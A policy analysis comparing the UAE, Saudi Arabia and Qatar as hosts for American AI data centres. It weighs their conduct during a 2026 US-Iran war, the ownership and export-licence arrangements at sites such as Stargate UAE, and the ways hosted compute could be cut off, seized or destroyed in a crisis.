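# The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar as hosts for American AI compute: which would be most reliable in a crisis

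## The question, the three states and the war of 2026

American technology companies are placing large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, three monarchies on the Persian Gulf. The three governments offer energy, capital and fast permission to build, and want American chips and protection in return. This puts some of the computers that American companies use to train and run AI models within range of Iranian missiles, in countries whose rulers also do a great deal of business with China. Which of the three would be the most dependable host if a crisis broke out during a period of very fast AI progress?

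Until this year, any answer relied mostly on treaties, press releases and guesses about the three governments' character. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran fired back at both Israel and the Gulf states. The war has not formally ended, and it provides most of the hard evidence on how the three governments behave when partnership with the United States brings them harm.

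### What a reliable host would do

Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house and power them. The host is the government of the country where a data centre stands. The owner is the American company entitled to use and control the compute, even if someone else holds legal title to the chips, as when the American company rents machines that a local company has bought.

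An owner-friendly host keeps the compute running under the owner's control, keeps others out, and does not use it as leverage in negotiations. A government can fail on any one of these and meet the other two. It could keep a data centre powered and cooled but reserve some of the chips for its own AI company. It could leave the owner in full control but let a foreign intelligence service get close to the machines. Or it could leave the compute alone but hint, during a negotiation over fighter jets, that it might have to reconsider hosting it. A host that wants to keep the machines on may also be unable to protect them.

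A takeoff is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. Nobody has observed one, so the effect of losing compute during it has to be reasoned out. Suppose that an owner and its closest rival are level, and that the capability of each, on whatever measure one likes, doubles every *T* weeks. The owner then loses a fraction *f* of its research compute for *L* weeks, and its research slows in proportion. When the compute comes back, the rival is ahead by a factor of

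2^(*fL*/*T*).

An owner that loses a quarter of its compute for four weeks loses one week of progress. If capability doubles every thirty weeks, its rival ends up about 2% ahead, which few customers would notice. If capability doubles every four weeks, the rival ends up about 19% ahead.

The formula is crude. It can overstate the slowdown, because a company that loses a quarter of its chips will drop its least useful experiments first, so its research should slow by less than a quarter. It can also understate the slowdown in a takeoff, when AI systems do much of the research and losing chips means losing researchers, whereas today human researchers can keep thinking during an outage. Spare capacity would be scarcer too, because every chip elsewhere would already be busy. A month's outage would erase a one-week lead but not a one-year lead. A takeoff-era crisis, then, is a political or military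 emergency during a takeoff, when losing compute for weeks could change who leads. That possibility also makes the compute a more tempting target and could let a host demand more for leaving it alone.

### The three states

The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven emirates with about 11 million people, roughly nine in ten of them foreigners. Its president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, also rules Abu Dhabi, the emirate that holds nearly all the oil. Dubai's economy relies on trade, finance and tourism, which depend on foreigners feeling safe. Dubai is about 150 kilometres from the Iranian coast and Abu Dhabi a little over 200. A pipeline carries part of Abu Dhabi's crude to a short stretch of Emirati coast outside the Strait of Hormuz, so that oil can be exported without passing through the strait. The Emirati leadership mainly wants advanced chips from Washington, for G42,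 Abu Dhabi's state-linked AI company, and for Stargate UAE, the campus planned around OpenAI. It also needs air defence. By 10 May 2026 Emirati forces had intercepted 551 Iranian ballistic missiles and 2,265 drones.

Saudi Arabia is far larger, with about 35 million people. King Salman reigns, and his son, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, runs the government as prime minister. Oil still pays for more than half of the state budget, and the crown prince plans to spend that money on industries that will outlast oil, including AI, which he is pursuing through a state company called Humain. The eastern oil fields are a little over 200 kilometres across the water from Iran, but Riyadh is some 600 kilometres away and the Red Sea coast well over a thousand. That distance helps against Iran but much less against the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen on the kingdom's southern border, who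 launched a wave of drones and missiles at Saudi Arabia in October. The Saudis want a defence commitment that would bind future American presidents, along with arms, civil nuclear technology and chips.

Qatar has about 3 million residents, of whom only around one in ten are citizens. The emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, rules, and his prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani, is also foreign minister and chief mediator. The country depends on liquefied natural gas, which it draws from a field it shares with Iran and ships through the Strait of Hormuz, its tankers' only way out. Iran's coast is about 200 kilometres from Qatar's northern tip. An Iranian strike on the gas complex at Ras Laffan cut Qatar's export capacity by nearly 17%, and repairs will take an estimated three to five years. Qatar hosts a major American air base and wants protection in exchange, but it also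 wants to remain able to talk to everybody. Qai, the Qatari state's AI company, entered the market later than G42 and Humain.

These priorities were apparent on 9 November, when President Trump met the Qatari prime minister at the White House. Trump said afterwards that Qatar and Saudi Arabia were eager for a peaceful settlement, the Bulgarian newspaper Sega reported in *Тръмп*. He did not include the UAE, but one remark is weak evidence of a difference between the three states.

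### The war, February to December 2026

- 28 February: US and Israeli forces opened the war with nearly 900 airstrikes and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Goel (2026), in *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'*. Iran struck Israel, American bases in Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE, and airports and oil facilities in the Gulf states, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026) sets out.
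- March: Iranian attacks on merchant ships brought traffic through the Strait of Hormuz almost to a halt. An Iranian strike on Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia injured 12 American troops.
- 7 April: Washington and Tehran agreed a two-week ceasefire with Pakistan's help; some accounts date it to the 8th. Talks in Islamabad failed on 12 April, and the US Navy then blockaded Iranian ports.
- 14 to 17 June: The two governments announced and then signed a memorandum of 14 paragraphs. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, lists its main terms: an end to military operations on all fronts, the immediate reopening of the strait, American waivers for Iranian oil sales, and up to 60 days to negotiate a final nuclear deal.
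- Late June: Washington blamed Iran for drone attacks on two vessels and retaliated. The negotiators met again in Doha all the same.
- 7 to 9 July: Iran targeted three tankers in the strait. Trump declared the deal "over", and US forces hit 90 targets in a second round of strikes, by the count in ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). Iran attacked Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar within hours, according to Alliance News' *Opening Strait of Hormuz to shipping is "priority" for UK government*.
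- 11 to 13 July: Iran declared the strait closed and hit a Cyprus-flagged ship, and the US struck again early on the 12th, as Raufoglu reported in *US Launches Fresh Strikes On Iran After Tehran Closes Strait Of Hormuz*. On the 13th Trump reinstated the blockade of Iranian ports.
- 1 or 2 August: Trump called off a large attack after governments in the region asked him to.
- September: After a pause of about a month, US forces resumed strikes on Iranian positions near the strait. Iran fired ballistic missiles at American bases in Jordan.
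- 9 November: Trump said the war was "militarily, effectively over". He kept the blockade.

By early December neither side had changed its position. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that Iran's top security official said on 4 December that the strait would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions, and that Trump thought he no longer needed a deal. Trump also thought it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes once it had a new government. On 3 December, Jeyaretnam (2026) raised the possibility in *Fighting With Iran Appears to Escalate Despite U.S. Claims of Calm* that US forces around the strait had taken more damage than Washington had disclosed.

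Accounts differ on whether the United States and Iran were negotiating. In November, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) described intensified diplomacy, while Tehran called the talks imaginary. On 1 December, a Qatari official spoke only of "ongoing communications", according to *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (The Times of Israel, 2026).

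Trump's forecasts of when the war would end were badly wrong, which may be the most useful fact in this chronology for anyone planning around an outage. On 1 March he expected the operation to last about four weeks or less. On 31 March he promised an end in two to three weeks, on 1 May he told Congress that hostilities had terminated, and in June he announced a great settlement. Emarat Al Youm's *من "أسابيع قليلة" إلى "انتهت عسكرياً* (2026) compares these statements with what followed. The war is now in its tenth month, so an owner who had planned for a four-week disruption based on the first forecast would have been wrong by a factor of nine or more.

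### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz is 34 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, and about a fifth of the world's oil passed through it before the war. Iran has never physically sealed the strait, but has closed it through threats and attacks, using mines, drones, boarding parties and a permit system. The United States has blocked ships travelling to and from Iranian ports. By late August, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026), both blockades were in place and no talks were under way.

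The extent of the strait's closure is disputed. One tracking site put visible traffic on 30 November at 5.4 crossings a day, about 6% of the 84.8 before the crisis. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, counts more than 4,000 commercial vessels that have crossed under its protection in recent months. Both figures appear in IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked*, and both can be true, because the tracker counts only ships that broadcast their position and captains who fear missiles have good reason to stop broadcasting. If "recent months" means five, the American figure comes to about 27 crossings a day, roughly a third of pre-crisis traffic. Preliminary estimates from October put the flow of oil at 82% of its pre-war level. Most of the oil therefore seems to be getting out, though at high cost and some danger. Counts of ships attacked in November range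 from 17 to 28, depending on the source and the waters covered.

The closure affects Qatar most. Saudi Arabia can pump crude to the Red Sea and the UAE can pump some to its outer coast, while Qatar's gas has to pass Iran. Chips travel by air, but transformers and cooling equipment generally come by sea, and Qatar is the only one of the three without a port outside the Gulf.

### Tests and promises

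Most of the ties between American AI companies and the three governments are promises that have not yet been tested by circumstances in which keeping them requires a sacrifice. They include contracts, investment pledges, the conditions attached to chip exports, ally status and presidential assurances of protection. These promises carry some weight, because a government that publicly breaks them faces consequences later. But the June memorandum is a reason not to rely too heavily on signatures. Two presidents signed it and Washington published the text, but it lasted only three weeks, although its negotiating period was to run for 60 days.

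The war did test the three governments in several ways. Iran fired on all of them because they host American forces, and each had to decide how closely to stand by Washington afterwards. On 29 July, Goel notes, Saudi jets flew with American ones against Iranian-backed militias in Iraq. At other times Gulf governments denied Washington the use of bases or airspace, and those refusals are also evidence of how far they would support it. The appeal that stopped the August attack is evidence of this too, but neither Goel nor Emarat Al Youm names the governments behind it, so it cannot count for or against any one of the three. Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf tested whether the hosts could protect compute, but showed little about whether they would leave it in its owner's hands.

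None of the three has yet had to decide whether to honour a large AI contract during a takeoff, and the war is an imperfect stand-in for that. Iran wanted to hurt the Americans and their hosts and had no use for the chips, so host and owner both wanted the missiles to stop. In a takeoff, the pressure could come from a government that wants the compute for itself, from Beijing with an offer, or from Washington with a demand that the host finds humiliating. The host's interests would then conflict with the owner's, and nine months of war have not put any of the three rulers in that position.

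## What American AI compute each state hosts, and who controls it

American companies already sell ordinary cloud services from data centres in all three states, but most of the AI compute that would matter in a takeoff does not exist yet. Only the UAE has a large AI site close to opening. Saudi Arabia is receiving chips in small batches and has begun building one big campus. Washington agreed to a large chip order for Qatar on 23 November.

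Several parties can share control of a data centre. A landlord holds the building and its grid connection, and someone owns the chips, which usually cost more than the building. An operator runs the machines and has the administrator passwords, and a tenant uses the computing power. In the United States, one company often fills all of these roles. In the Gulf, a company close to the ruling family usually owns the building and sometimes the chips, while American companies operate the machines or rent computing power.

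A site's size can be measured by its IT power, the megawatts of electricity that reach the computers themselves, or in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) corresponds to roughly 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or two kilowatts per chip.

### Stargate UAE

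When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus, the largest outside the United States. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 builds the campus and operates it with American companies. Only American hyperscalers (very large cloud companies) and approved cloud providers may use the compute, and the two governments work together on know-your-customer checks, which establish who is really renting the machines. The UAE may import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with deliveries matched to Emirati investment in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*.

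Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the campus. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centres, projects 200 megawatts and about 253,000 H100-equivalents for December 2026. It projects the full gigawatt, with about 2 million H100-equivalents, for January 2028.

It is unclear whether the first 200 megawatts have opened. Epoch AI still put the site at 0 megawatts in its 18 November update. Its December date rests on a satellite image of two partly finished buildings, taken in November 2025, three months before the war. Epoch AI compared them with a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman, which was three to six months ahead but progressing more slowly. In October, El Colombiano described the first phase as almost finished and quoted a state AI company executive as saying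 that work had never stopped. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, found progress unclear that same month. The first phase is probably near completion, but the executive had an interest in sounding confident, and nobody outside the project has confirmed that it is running.

Everything beyond the first phase is still only planned. The satellite image showed no clear sign of further buildings, and Epoch AI's estimate for the full gigawatt depends on eight more going up soon afterwards. Iran has since threatened the site by name. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters they expected the 5-gigawatt campus to become a network of data centres across the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Work on the first phase should continue at the current site, with added protection. Reuters could not establish how the changes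 would affect the timetable, but January 2028 now looks early for the full gigawatt.

Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. It is unsure because the reported export agreements would allow G42, Oracle or both to acquire 100,000 advanced chips a year, enough to fill about 200 megawatts of data center capacity. Any chips Oracle bought would be American property in an Emirati building, while OpenAI would only rent those G42 bought. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the site, so Americans would probably control access to the systems whoever owns the chips.

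Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, OpenAI's landlord. He would therefore also advise the president on what to do with the site in a crisis. OpenAI could take a problem with power or access to him, and he would have the authority to fix it that day, but if he were responsible for the problem, OpenAI would have almost nobody else in the country to appeal to.

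The Emirati state also claims a say in how companies run their machines. Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) quotes Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's head of cyber security, as saying in November that data centres "have to be secured as sovereign assets from the first design drawing". He wanted protection to cover every vendor with remote access to a facility's systems, which includes an American company that administers its chips from Texas.

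### Microsoft and Amazon in the UAE

Microsoft already runs AI chips in the UAE. In November 2025 it said it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there, an older model, and American licences to ship the equivalent of another 60,400. Together these equal roughly 26,000 H100s, about a tenth of the number projected for Stargate's first phase. That month Microsoft and G42 also announced another 200 megawatts of capacity from Khazna, G42's data-centre company, with the first of it due before the end of 2026. Microsoft ships chips under its own licences, so its position is stronger than that of a tenant that rents chips from the data centre's owner.

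When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which governs much of their relationship. Despite its name, the agreement is between the companies, which drew it up in consultation with the US and UAE governments. G42 accepted rules on security, export controls and customer vetting, having already promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board. He said in 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties for a breach through arbitration in London, which would keep the dispute out of Emirati courts.

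More is publicly known about the remedies in this agreement than about those in any other AI deal in the three states. The remedies suit a commercial dispute better than a crisis, because arbitration takes at least months and the outcome of a takeoff could be decided in weeks. The agreement also binds G42 but not the Emirati state, so Microsoft would probably have a weak claim if the government ordered G42 to breach it.

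G42's assets in the United States may restrain it more, because American courts could reach them. Its cloud arm, Core42, is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026).

Amazon owns and operates its cloud business in the UAE without an Emirati partner. Iran hit two of its facilities in March, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones (EnterpriseAM). American ownership reduces the risk that a landlord interferes, but it does not protect facilities from missiles.

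### Saudi Arabia

Humain has announced far more than it has built. Its targets are 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). The next delivery it has on order is 14 megawatts, or about 6,000 Blackwell chips, which Humain's cloud service expects before the end of 2026.

On 8 November, Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund signed two loans to Humain worth up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) puts $293 million of this toward chips, enough for about 25 megawatts, and $373 million toward substations and power lines, enough for a future gigawatt. The loans, which are not Humain's only source of funds, pay for about 1.5% of the chips that the 2027 target implies. Nexithon Technologies reads them as a bet that grid connections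 will be scarcer than chips.

One American customer, the Californian video-model company Luma AI, told Semafor that it would start using Saudi compute within weeks, mainly for inference, which means running finished models rather than training new ones. Humain had just led a $900 million investment in Luma, so it is partly funding its own customer. An outage would inconvenience Luma's users but would hardly slow frontier research. Amazon was also preparing to launch its Saudi cloud project in 2026, according to *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026).

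The main construction site is at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September that Humain and the Saudi company DataVolt had begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus. DataVolt will own and operate the site. The first foreign customer named there is Nebius, a non-American cloud company based in Amsterdam, which has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts from late 2027.

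Humain has also set aside 50 megawatts of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips, from mid-2027, for an American client it has not named. That capacity is part of an 84-megawatt plan that still depends on final agreements, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

The best-known American project in Saudi Arabia is still only an announcement. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that Elon Musk said in November 2025 that his AI company xAI would develop a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* calls the deal a framework agreement, which leaves the binding terms to later contracts. If it goes ahead, it would be xAI's first large site outside the United States. Who owns the chips would then matter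 a great deal, but the public terms do not specify this.

Washington approved 35,000 chips for Humain, enough for about 70 megawatts. On the same day, Humain announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for sites in Saudi Arabia and the United States, and a joint venture with AMD and Cisco for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* reports both Humain plans.

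### Qatar

Microsoft and Google run general cloud services from Qatar, but no large AI site there is known to be operating. The state launched Qai in December 2025 as part of its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority. Qai's first public deal was a $20 billion joint venture with Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, to develop AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad (Warner, 2025, *Qatar launches $20B AI push to compete with Saudi, UAE*). An unknown share of that money will be spent outside Qatar. Qai plans to reach 500 megawatts by 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *Qatar AI Push Relies on Low-Cost Electricity as Long-Term Economic Risks Mount*.

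On 23 November, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI). Qai may receive up to 100,000 of them. The other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate, but the announcement does not name the companies.

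At two kilowatts each, 300,000 chips would need about 600 megawatts, and newer chips would need more. Qatar therefore has permission for more chips than Qai expects to be able to power a year after the deal ends, unless the American companies build substantial capacity themselves.

Sources differ on who will own the American sites. The Commerce Department describes data centres "operated by" American companies, while The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) describes them as American-owned. The official wording is the safer guide, and it specifies only who will operate the sites. If Qai owns the buildings, the American operators will depend on their landlord much as OpenAI does in Abu Dhabi.

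### What Washington permits, and for how long

The US Commerce Department decides which advanced chips each state can import by issuing export licences, which allow shipments to named buyers under set conditions.

In July 2025, weeks after the Emirati deal was announced, American newspapers reported that Commerce officials were holding up sales because they feared that chips bought by G42 might reach China. Another obstacle was that the two sides had not finalised the Emirati investments that were to accompany the chips. The Commerce Department issued the first licences, worth several billion dollars, that autumn. On 19 November 2025 it approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for G42 and the same number for Humain. G42's chips would fill only about a third of Stargate's first phase, so the rest had to come through other buyers or later approvals. Both companies had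 to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department had not published as of January 2026. The Middle East Institute urged it to do so.

In July 2026 the UAE moved well ahead of Saudi Arabia in access to American chips. A new US rule placed it in an export category with NATO members and other close allies, and allowed G42 and Core42 to buy advanced chips without a licence. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, Amazon and xAI, may do the same for their Emirati sites. According to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department justified the change partly by the UAE's "key role" in the war on Iran. A later administration that valued the UAE's wartime support less could therefore revoke the new status.

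G42's and Core42's status lasts until 6 April 2027. By then they must either become American companies or apply to the department again, and the rule does not specify what becoming an American company involves. June Park, a political economist interviewed by EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status rather than restructure the companies. Saudi Arabia has only a licence, which Washington can revoke for a particular product or user.

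Under a further rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, chips bound for the UAE need a licence unless everyone in the transaction is on a preapproved list, which presumably includes the companies named in July (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The rule also requires exporters anywhere in the world to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or Chinese parent companies remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". At about 15,800 units per H100, that limit is roughly 760 H100s, or 0.3% of what Epoch AI projects for Stargate's first phase.

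These rules take effect when the next chip is shipped. If a licence lapses, the chips already installed keep running, and a host that rented them to a forbidden customer would mainly risk future deliveries. That is a strong deterrent for a government that plans to buy chips for another decade, but a weaker one if it expects the chips it already has to decide the AI race.

### Who can switch off, enter or re-let each site

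Most of the contracts are not public, so the powers listed for each party in the table below are inferred from who owns and who operates the site. The host government also has power over every site because it controls the grid, the police and the law. Re-letting a site means renting its chips to a different customer.

| Site | Status | Who can switch it off | Who can enter | Who can re-let it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
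| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Nearly finished; opening unconfirmed | G42 through the building; OpenAI and Oracle through the machines | G42, OpenAI and Oracle | Probably G42, within American rules |
| Microsoft's capacity in G42 buildings, UAE | Partly running; 200 MW more announced | G42 through the building; Microsoft through the machines | G42 and Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Amazon's cloud, UAE | Running, with war damage | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon |
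| Humain's own cloud, Saudi Arabia | Next 14 MW due by the end of 2026 | Humain | Humain | Humain, within licence conditions |
| Oxagon, Saudi Arabia | First 100 MW under construction | DataVolt | DataVolt, and tenants as their contracts allow | Whoever holds title to the chips, not yet public |
| xAI and Humain, 500 MW, Saudi Arabia | Framework agreement | Not yet public | Not yet public | Not yet public |
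| American-operated sites, Qatar | Up to 200,000 chips agreed; no tenant named | The operator, and the landlord if there is a separate one | The operator, and any separate landlord | Whoever holds title to the chips, within American rules |
| Qai's sites, Qatar | Up to 100,000 chips agreed | Qai | Qai | Qai, after customer checks |

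## How hosted compute can be lost in a crisis

An American company could lose compute in the Gulf in four ways. The host could seize the machines or deny the company access to them. An enemy of the host or of the United States could destroy the site or cut its connections to the outside world. The host could let a rival use the chips or learn from what runs on them. Finally, the US government could end the arrangement.

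Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) gives a similar list of dangers: theft, foreign jurisdiction, dependence on the host and physical attack. These all come from abroad, but the list should also include a cutoff by Washington, because the supply of chips to the Gulf depends on American rules that changed in July and again in November.

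### Refusal by the host

The host's simplest way to withhold compute is to cut the electricity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) lists Emirati officials' power to make state-owned utilities prioritise AI data centres among the reasons the UAE builds so quickly. The same officials could tell the utilities to cut power to a data centre. Its chips would stop when the batteries and generators ran out, probably within minutes or days, depending on the fuel on site. The host could restore power at any time and give an innocent explanation for the cut. Leicht's *Datacenter Delusions* lists "energy shortages", double bookings and necessary repairs among the ways a state with a lot of compute could hold back supply without losing its customers. In August, when air conditioning strains the grid, the data centre's owner might need a week to work out whether a shortage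 was real.

Barring American technicians from the site would cause a slower loss of compute. Guards could turn the technicians away within an hour, but the machines would keep running and the owner could still access them remotely. The damage would build up over weeks as failed chips, pumps and cables went unrepaired.

The host could also cancel foreign engineers' residence permits, which would probably take days. The UAE would struggle to replace them. Only about 15% of its AI talent was educated in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia, according to an estimate in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). That estimate covers AI workers in general, and the share may differ for data-centre technicians. Expelling the engineers makes more sense for a government that wants to shut the site down than for one that wants to run it.

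A network cutoff is the most dangerous way for an owner to lose hosted compute. The host government licenses the carriers that connect the site, and if it ordered them to disconnect, the owner would lose the use of its chips in minutes. The machines would stay on with the owner's models still stored in them, and people inside the building could still reach the hardware, but the owner could no longer erase anything.

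A host government could use its laws and courts to justify interfering with hosted compute. Brookings points out that host governments may have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations. A court could also freeze equipment during a payment dispute or forbid a company from shutting it down. Lawsuits usually take months, but a judge can issue a temporary order in days, and a Gulf ruler who wanted one would probably get it. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies," which would let foreign governments and companies keep their data and systems under their own national laws, even in data centers abroad. This would help an American company in court but would not restore its electricity if the power were cut off.

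The host could seize the site. Soldiers could occupy a data centre in an hour, but using it would take longer, perhaps weeks, because the new operators would need passwords, software and people who knew the system. The host could also take the chips away. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100s are portable enough to smuggle, while some larger chips are much harder to steal.

Seizure would be easier if the host country's own company already owned the chips. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested in 2025 that American officials might fear a single national project taking over every chip on the Abu Dhabi campus, especially if G42 owned the cluster and American companies only rented portions of it. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE. If so, a seizure could begin with G42 ending the leases, without military force.

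### American replies

The owner's fastest response to a seizure is to delete or lock its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI model. This could take minutes if the owner still had a connection, so a host that wanted the models would cut the network before entering the building. The owner could set its machines to lock automatically whenever they lost contact with it, but an accidental cable break would then shut down the site too. Deleting or locking the weights also protects only the owner's secrets and doesn't recover any compute.

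Washington can halt chip exports within days. The Commerce Department filed its November rule on the 16th, and it took effect on the 19th (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The July rule that favoured the UAE took effect the day it was filed (Global Sanctions, *US eases UAE export controls*, 2026). The department threatens countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule with penalties including import restrictions, a lower export status and temporary export bans on the companies involved (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). It could presumably use similar measures against a host that seized chips. But the host would feel the loss slowly, since data centres replace their servers every three to six years.

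If manufacturers stopped sending spare parts, the site would probably degrade over weeks or months. Washington could also block some software updates, because the November rule covers software and technology associated with advanced chips, according to Holland & Knight. Software already on the machines would mostly keep working.

The heaviest threat Washington can make against a host is to withdraw military protection. Gulf governments hope that hosting American AI companies will give Washington a reason to defend them. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations calls AI "the mother of all insurance policies" in Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing*. A president could end the commitment to defend a host in a day, although moving air-defence batteries out would take weeks. The threat would frighten a host most during a missile attack, but carrying it out then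 would leave the American data centre exposed. Washington could therefore carry out the threat only after giving up on the site.

Most of the ways a host could cut off American access to compute work within days, while most American responses would take months to hurt the host. In ordinary times, the host's desire for future chips is enough to deter it despite that delay. Leicht calls embezzling imported chips "strategic suicide" under those conditions. But he thinks it remains an option if conflict between the United States and China escalates and seems likely to be decided by AI capabilities, because switching sides with two million H100-equivalents could then give a host substantial leverage. That is about the size of Stargate UAE's planned full gigawatt, so the UAE would be much less tempted during the first phase.

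### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that a host gains leverage once a foreign company has built something there, an idea that became known as the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how it works. Before a company invests, it can go elsewhere, so the government offers good terms. Once the company has sunk its money into a mine or plant it cannot move, the government can hold the investment hostage. Meanwhile, local firms learn the business, and if the project turns out more profitable than expected, the original terms start to look too generous. The government then demands more, from higher taxes to ownership of the whole company.

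Vernon's idea explains the nationalisations of mines and oil companies in the 1970s quite well, but even then companies could protect themselves. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, two American companies fared very differently. Kennecott obtained nearly full compensation because it had built alliances in Chile and abroad, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, received nothing.

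The idea fits manufacturing much less well, especially in high technology. A study of India from 1973 to 1985, which Eden and colleagues summarise, found that foreign companies with more advanced technology and larger investments were better able to hold on to their terms over successive negotiations. In Mexico the government's position was strongest when foreign carmakers wanted to enter the market, and it weakened as they became part of the economy. The promise of further technology kept the government interested.

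An AI data centre is like a mine in that nobody can move the building or its grid connection. But about 80% of the capital cost is IT equipment, according to Bank of America research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, and this equipment is more like the technology in a factory. A government that seized an oil field in the 1970s could pump from it for decades, whereas the machines in a cluster seized today would lose much of their value within a few years, and the government would have nowhere else to buy equivalents in bulk. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect China to make only 1 to 2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026. The obsolescing bargain should therefore be weak for AI compute in ordinary times.

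A takeoff would weaken that protection, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that honouring the deal gives the host one unit of benefit a year, and that seizing the chips gives it four units at once and nothing afterwards. If the host values each year at a fraction *δ* of the year before, honouring the deal is worth

1 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 1/(1 − *δ*).

A patient host with *δ* = 0.9 values the deal at ten units and honors it. If the host thinks the AI race may be over within a year, *δ* might fall to 0.5. The deal is then worth two units, and seizure is worth more. The calculation leaves out some things that would restrain a real government, such as the loss of American protection or of money invested in the United States.

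A host is more likely to take milder steps than to seize the compute. Just Security suggested that a host that felt cheated, or decided AI was too important to leave to others, might freeze payments or turn back to Chinese suppliers. It might also ask for a larger share of the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosts with OPEC, and think a host with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI infrastructure could do real harm if it could credibly threaten to take it offline. Leicht estimated in 2025 that the UAE might reach 5 to 10% of world compute if everything went to plan, but the war has since made that less likely.

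### Destruction and isolation

An attacker can stop a data centre without hitting its chips by disabling the cooling, transformers or generators, according to Brookings. Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's sites in March caused structural damage, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage.

Repairs could easily outlast a crisis. Buyers in North America now wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, and sometimes five, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A Gulf government could probably pay to jump the queue, but even a few months would be a very long wait during a takeoff. Owners can reinforce buildings, put them underground and jam drones, but Brookings considers these measures costly and says they may fail against sustained swarms of cheap drones. No host can guarantee a site's safety in a contract.

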